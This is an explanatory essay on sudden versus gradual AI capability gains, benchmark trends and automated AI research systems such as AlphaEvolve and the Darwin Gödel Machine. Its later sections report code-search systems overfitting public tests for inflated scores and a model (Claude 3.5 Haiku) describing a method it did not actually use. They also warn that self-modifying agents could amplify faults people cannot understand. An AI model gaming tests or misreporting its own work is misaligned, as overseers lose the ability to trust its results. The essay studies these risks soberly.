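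Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied complete training runs of Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints and ten seeds per size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. When they learned it varied from seed to seed, but larger models generally learned it sooner.

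When the model learned the task, the probability of the right answer rose sharply between two checkpoints, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, and several attention heads changed at the same time. The researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the previous checkpoint, and this alone recovered most of the new ability. In an artificial puzzle where they knew the right pattern in advance, steering the network towards it made learning smooth and almost immediate. An engineer who understands a mechanism can therefore sometimes remove the jump.

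All these models are tiny compared with leading ones, and larger models usually learned more reliably, although Zhao and colleagues found that widening the networks sometimes made them less likely to succeed at a counting task. Even so, chance probably matters most for abilities at the limit of what a model of a given size can learn. A developer's newest model will always have some abilities at that limit, and it is usually trained only once.

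### Studying a model's history

Naomi Saphra of Harvard University, who worked on the experiments with Zhao, thinks researchers should study trained models as biologists study descent. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she adapts a famous remark by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." (The procedure is "stochastic" because each step uses a random sample of the data.)

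Saphra mainly argues that researchers can draw the wrong conclusions from examining a finished network. Some image networks contain neurons that respond strongly only to pictures of one kind of thing, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but the networks performed better when researchers prevented such neurons from forming. Saphra compares these features to vestigial organs, which persist because of how an animal evolved. She also cites a language model in which an internal structure formed just before the model's grammar improved rapidly. This timing is better evidence that the two are connected than finding both in the finished model.

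If a structure and a behaviour appear together across many training runs that differ only in their random seed, they are probably linked. Lenski's group could likewise learn more from twelve bacterial populations and a freezer of old samples than from a single living population. But developers of large models seldom share checkpoints, and outsiders can almost never compare two runs.

Saphra's case does not require training to be blind, because a directed process also has a history, and early accidents can affect what it produces later. She supports the evolution view on how people should investigate a network, which is a separate question from whether new abilities will surprise its developers.

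### The record of leading models

According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from nearly 40 tests into one number per model. Globaia, a site that charts the index, explains that the scale is arbitrary. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models have meaning.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, though the figures from before 2023 are very uncertain. The faster phase roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to improve at working through a problem before answering. Epoch AI later reported that since the first reasoning model, in September 2024, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. Developers adopted the new method to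 improve reasoning, so the change in pace resembles an engineering advance more than an accident.

The growth of METR's time horizon also accelerated by 40%, a change that Epoch AI dates to October 2024. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

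Scores on single tests have risen much more abruptly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the test came out in March, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. In the foundation's later results, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. GPT-6 Astra got that score with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

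On Epoch AI's index, the same model was close to the existing trend. It scored 167, 17 points above GPT-5, which had come out 13 months earlier. That is a gain of about 16 points a year.

### Did Mythos Preview break the trend?

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes some unpublished tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that Anthropic's models followed a clear line on it until Mythos Preview rose above that line. The company attributes the gain to advances by its human researchers but has not published the details.

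The writer Ramez Naam converted the results to Epoch AI's scale and concluded instead that Mythos Preview broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not for the industry. Earlier Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's, and this one was narrowly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the conversion meant anything. Mowshowitz thinks it probably does, but he thinks Claude models should be compared with one another, since they share the weaknesses that had lowered their scores on this index.

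Epoch AI describes the industry's best score as rising in a straight line over a period that includes the announcement of Mythos Preview, although its separate analysis of security tests put the model about seven months ahead of trend. METR's time horizon cannot settle the question, because its estimate for an early version was at least 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that point. The evidence best supports the view that Mythos Preview was a jump for one company and one field, and much less of one for AI as a whole.

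Scott Alexander argued that even the security advance was mostly continuous, since scores on Cybench had climbed from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. He added that any steady trend can look sudden on a badly chosen test. If an AI starts with an IQ of 100 and gains a point a year, its score on tasks that require an IQ of 120 will jump from zero to 100% in year 20. Mowshowitz replied that those are sometimes the tasks that matter. If no model can break into a piece of software one year and many can the next, the software needs protection in time for that jump, even if the models' underlying ability grew steadily.

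### How a smooth average can contain sudden abilities

A simple version of the mathematics behind such an index gives a model's score on one test as

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's general capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *s* measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. If *s* is 0.5, a model 6 points below the test's difficulty scores about 5%, and one 6 points above it scores about 95%. At 15 points a year, leading models cover those 12 points in less than ten months. The test seems to go from impossible to easy while capability rises at a constant rate.

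By the same formula, the rise on ARC-AGI-3 would fit steady progress if *s* were about 0.85. In March, when every model scored below 1%, nobody had the data to estimate *s*. Even a forecaster who knew the trend in general capability precisely might not have known when scores on this test would rise.

An average can also be smooth because it combines many separate jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a hypothesis by Eric Michaud and others that language consists of a huge number of small skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' artificial puzzles, the network had to learn 16 rules and picked them up abruptly, so the total loss fell in visible steps. If a language model learns millions of such rules at different times, the individual steps disappear in the total. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that the 80 versions of their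 language model had very similar training losses, even when their multiple-choice results fell into separate groups.

The jump on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore consistent with the engineering view. Developers knew about the test and could work towards it, as aircraft designers worked towards an Atlantic crossing. But the engineering view also leads people to expect abilities to improve visibly from one version to the next, and that expectation fails when an ability depends on many steps or on parts that work only together. Developers can often still see gradual improvement by scoring the steps separately, if they have already identified the ability.

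The experiments on induction heads and random seeds fit the evolution view better, since nobody planned those mechanisms and chance affected when they appeared. They also count against a stronger version of that view, in which larger models become ever more erratic, because greater size generally made success more likely, except on the counting task. In larger models, the uncertainty is about harder abilities, including some for which nobody has written a test.

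## Does automated AI research bring back blind search?

People make most of the decisions in the outer loop, but AI systems have begun to make some. In several of these systems, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the better versions become starting points for further changes. This resembles variation and selection, so automating AI research could make AI development more like evolution, even though the changes gradient descent makes are not blind.

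### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that Google DeepMind built to improve computer programs. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that scores any version. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier versions, along with a few others as inspiration.
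2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. A language model reads the prompt and writes edits to the parent.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the test, often starting with easy cases so that it can drop bad versions early.
5. It adds the new version and its score to the database.

The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps a variety, so the search does not settle on one approach too soon. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the process as a loop that "mimics natural selection", in which the language model supplies the mutations and the user's test measures fitness.

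AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best comparable method since 1969 needed 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. Much of the training time goes to multiplying large tables of numbers, which the software first divides into blocks. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing block sizes made one such operation 23% faster on average than the rule written by Google's experts, and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures suggest that the operation took up about 5% of training time. The search took days, whereas engineers usually spend months on such work. The new rule speeds up the multiplication without changing its result, so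 it should not give Gemini any unexpected abilities.

Another result shows that people can sometimes understand what a search has found. Google's data centres waste capacity when a machine runs out of processing power but still has spare memory, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve found a formula that helps decide which machine should run each job:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

*c* is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job needs, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Higher scores are better. Suppose a job needs half the free processing power on either of two machines. On the first it also needs half the free memory, so the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On the second it needs only a tenth of the free memory, so the score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The first machine scores higher because the job uses equal shares of its free processing power and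 memory.

Google deployed the formula, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Novikov and colleagues explain that Google chose this approach over reinforcement learning partly because a short piece of code is easier to interpret, debug and predict than a neural network.

The program behind the matrix result is harder to understand. It took 15 successive edits to produce, and it searches for solutions by gradient descent with random noise added in several places. Comments in the code give a purpose for many of the changes. But a higher score for the whole program does not show that every change helped, or that the helpful ones worked for the reasons given.

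### An agent that rewrites its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed a theoretical "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice and replace them with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. Each round has four steps:

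1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent reads the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, then on more if it does well. An agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

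After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The researchers also tested two versions of the system with parts removed, and both did worse than the full system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to later agents never improved the process of making changes. Its scores rose at first and then levelled off. In the other, the system had no archive and always modified the most recent working agent, so one bad change made further progress harder.

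The archive preserves changes that become useful only later. The line of agents leading to the best one on SWE-bench included two drops in score, so a search that kept only improvements would have abandoned it. In Lenski's experiment, nothing similar protected the early mutations that helped citrate use evolve.

The agents discovered fairly ordinary improvements, such as replacing particular pieces of text instead of whole files, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The improvements also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5% of tasks, while the original solved 19.0%.

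Selecting by score can make progress look larger than it is. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full test. Some of this gap is probably luck, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate an agent's ability.

The Darwin Gödel Machine did not change the parameters of its language model or the rules for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a later system, Hyperagents, can also edit its own procedure for making improvements. Another later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides the search with a measure calculated over a whole branch of the family tree, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

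### Training experiments that run overnight

Autoresearch, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, applies a similar method directly to training. As Garry's List describes the process, a person writes plain-text instructions on how to approach the research, and an AI agent then changes the training code and uses it to train a small language model for five minutes. The agent keeps or drops the change depending on the resulting score, then tries another. At 12 runs an hour, it can complete about a hundred experiments overnight.

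Unlike a faster multiplication method, these edits can change the network's architecture and training settings, and therefore what it learns. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy wants many agents to explore in parallel, like a research community. He also thinks agents can search this way for improvements in any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate.

### Replacing the informed proposer

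A language model proposes changes using what it has learned about programming and neural networks, so its proposals are not random in the way mutations are. They are closer to being "blind" in Vincenti's weaker sense, in which engineers explore beyond what they know.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that knowledge contributes to autoresearch. The researchers gave each method 24 hours of training time and repeated the experiment three times. Some methods could edit the code freely, while others could change only 14 settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, within ranges the researchers chose. The starting score was about 0.991 bits per byte, a form of the loss, so lower is better.

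| Method | What it could change | Best score (average) | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| AI agent using Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| AI agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | The training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE, a statistical method | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Statistical method combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |

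Random choice produced about a quarter as much improvement as Claude Opus 4.6. TPE, which records which settings have scored well and proposes more like them, matched Claude without using any knowledge of neural networks. The gap between TPE and Claude is far smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the experiment does not show which is better. A combination of the two did best, with the language model proposing 30% of the trials.

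Learning from earlier scores can therefore replace much expertise when there are only 14 settings to adjust, which is a much easier search than mutating a million parameters. The researchers also did not try random edits to the code, which would usually produce a program that does not run. An informed proposer can search badly too. The Qwen agent, which had the worst result in the table, kept trying similar settings and hardly improved on the starting point.

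### Removing selection

AlphaEvolve's developers tested a version without evolution, which gave the language model the same initial program every time. It did worse than the full system on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and the "kissing number" problem (finding how many spheres can touch a central one).

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, got a different result. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, to two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. The first method used a language model to generate many programs independently and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second gave the model a random sample of earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring those with high scores. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve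 on six.

Both simple methods still pick the best program at the end, so the experiment removes selection only during the search. It also included only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Repeated selection may matter more in longer searches. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, the simple methods found arrangements of 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found one of 402. AlphaEvolve had found one of 593, probably with a much larger budget.

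People's choices sometimes had a larger effect. With expert hints in the prompt, ShinkaEvolve found a particular arrangement of circles in all three runs, but without them it succeeded in only one of three. On another problem, where lower values are better, every method improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482.

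This fits the experience of AlphaEvolve's users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide the system towards valid solutions. Even when the search is automatic, people still need to understand the problem if they have to define what counts as a good answer.

### What the searches change

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but structural changes were more likely to raise a program's score. The researchers also took programs from the middle of several mathematical searches and tuned only their settings, using 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole search.

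The systems also wasted effort. Typically, about 30% of the lines they added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. A human engineer might do this occasionally, but would be less likely to after learning why the first attempt failed.

To see whether breakthroughs were accidents, the researchers took the prompts that had produced 36 record-setting programs and gave each one to a language model ten times. The model almost never reproduced the original program, but its new programs typically reached about 76% of the original score. Much of the progress was therefore repeatable even though the details were not, as with fitness in Lenski's twelve populations.

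A high score did not always mean a better program. Pelleriti and colleagues checked the results on programming competition problems against private tests that the systems had not seen. Two of the four systems had overfitted the public tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its rating on the private tests fell by 1,610 points.

Chance alone can create false improvements. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.001. The best of the 100 will, on average, look about 0.0025 better than the original. An agent that keeps this change has learned nothing, though it will probably have a plausible explanation for the apparent improvement. Repeating the most promising experiments would expose many such mistakes.

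These searches therefore do not make changes blindly, but people may still not understand how the result works, depending on what the search produces. A person can read AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula. A person can also read a training script found by autoresearch, but not the network it produces. The same is true of a script written by a person, so automation does not create this problem, though it could make it worse if nobody knows why the script contains what it does.

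### How far the laboratories have moved

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, so an independent check would be valuable. The share measures who leads the work, not how much the work speeds up progress or how well people understand it.

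The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside leading laboratories.

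eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that OpenAI's agents do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, while people still decide what needs doing. eWeek notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent can spend a day on an experiment that no person would have thought worth running.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, reports an outside test. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions.

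Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge an answer partly by how much it resembles their own. Still, the result is consistent with how the search systems have performed. Agents do well when a program can score each attempt, and an open research question usually has no such score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models reproduced about 20% of the published results on a test called CORE-Bench in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later, but that test comes with the original code and data and a known answer.

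As agents write more code, checking it takes up a larger share of people's time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law. If writing code takes 80% of a project's time and reviewing it takes 20%, then writing the code instantly would make the project only five times as fast. To go faster, a company has to review less carefully or let AI systems review the code.

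### More surprises or better engineering?

This bottleneck could lead to more surprises. Agents can try far more changes than people can study, and competition gives companies a reason to keep whatever scores well. Each accepted change becomes part of the starting point for the next, so a development process could gradually accumulate components whose effects nobody has examined. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce increasingly complex systems that people struggle to understand, and that if a test omits something important, the search could amplify a fault over many generations.

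OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also sees growing dangers in faster AI research. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki wants companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory.

The opposing argument is that human researchers already keep changes they cannot explain, as Shazeer did with SwiGLU, and AI researchers could investigate more of them. After finding an improvement, an agent could remove each part of it in turn, repeat the experiment with different random seeds, and test whether the gain holds in a larger model. People often skip this work because it is tedious and expensive. Agents could also keep complete records and write down a prediction before every run. Development would then involve both more search and more understanding.

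This is possible, but the systems described here do little of it unless people ask them to. A written explanation is also weak evidence of understanding, since Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition after using a different one. A prediction made before the experiment is harder to fake. Suppose an agent plans 100 changes, 20 of which will help, and has to predict which 20. Random guessing would identify about four of them. An agent that regularly identified 15 would understand something about training, even if it couldn't explain it.

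A laboratory could test whether that understanding reaches people by asking its researchers to predict what happens when each of a sample of accepted changes is removed. If their predictions got worse as agents led more of the work, the laboratory would be relying on search that its staff no longer understood. If the agents' predictions were still improving, the laboratory would still have foresight, but its staff would depend on AI systems for it.

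These tests cover only effects that someone has decided to measure. To find other abilities, outsiders could test for any that are missing from the developers' dated list of expectations. Comparing models developed with different amounts of automated research would show whether automation brings more surprises, provided the outsiders searched equally hard each time. They would also have to account for the models' size and general ability, because testers can find more in a more capable model, whether people or automated systems designed its training.
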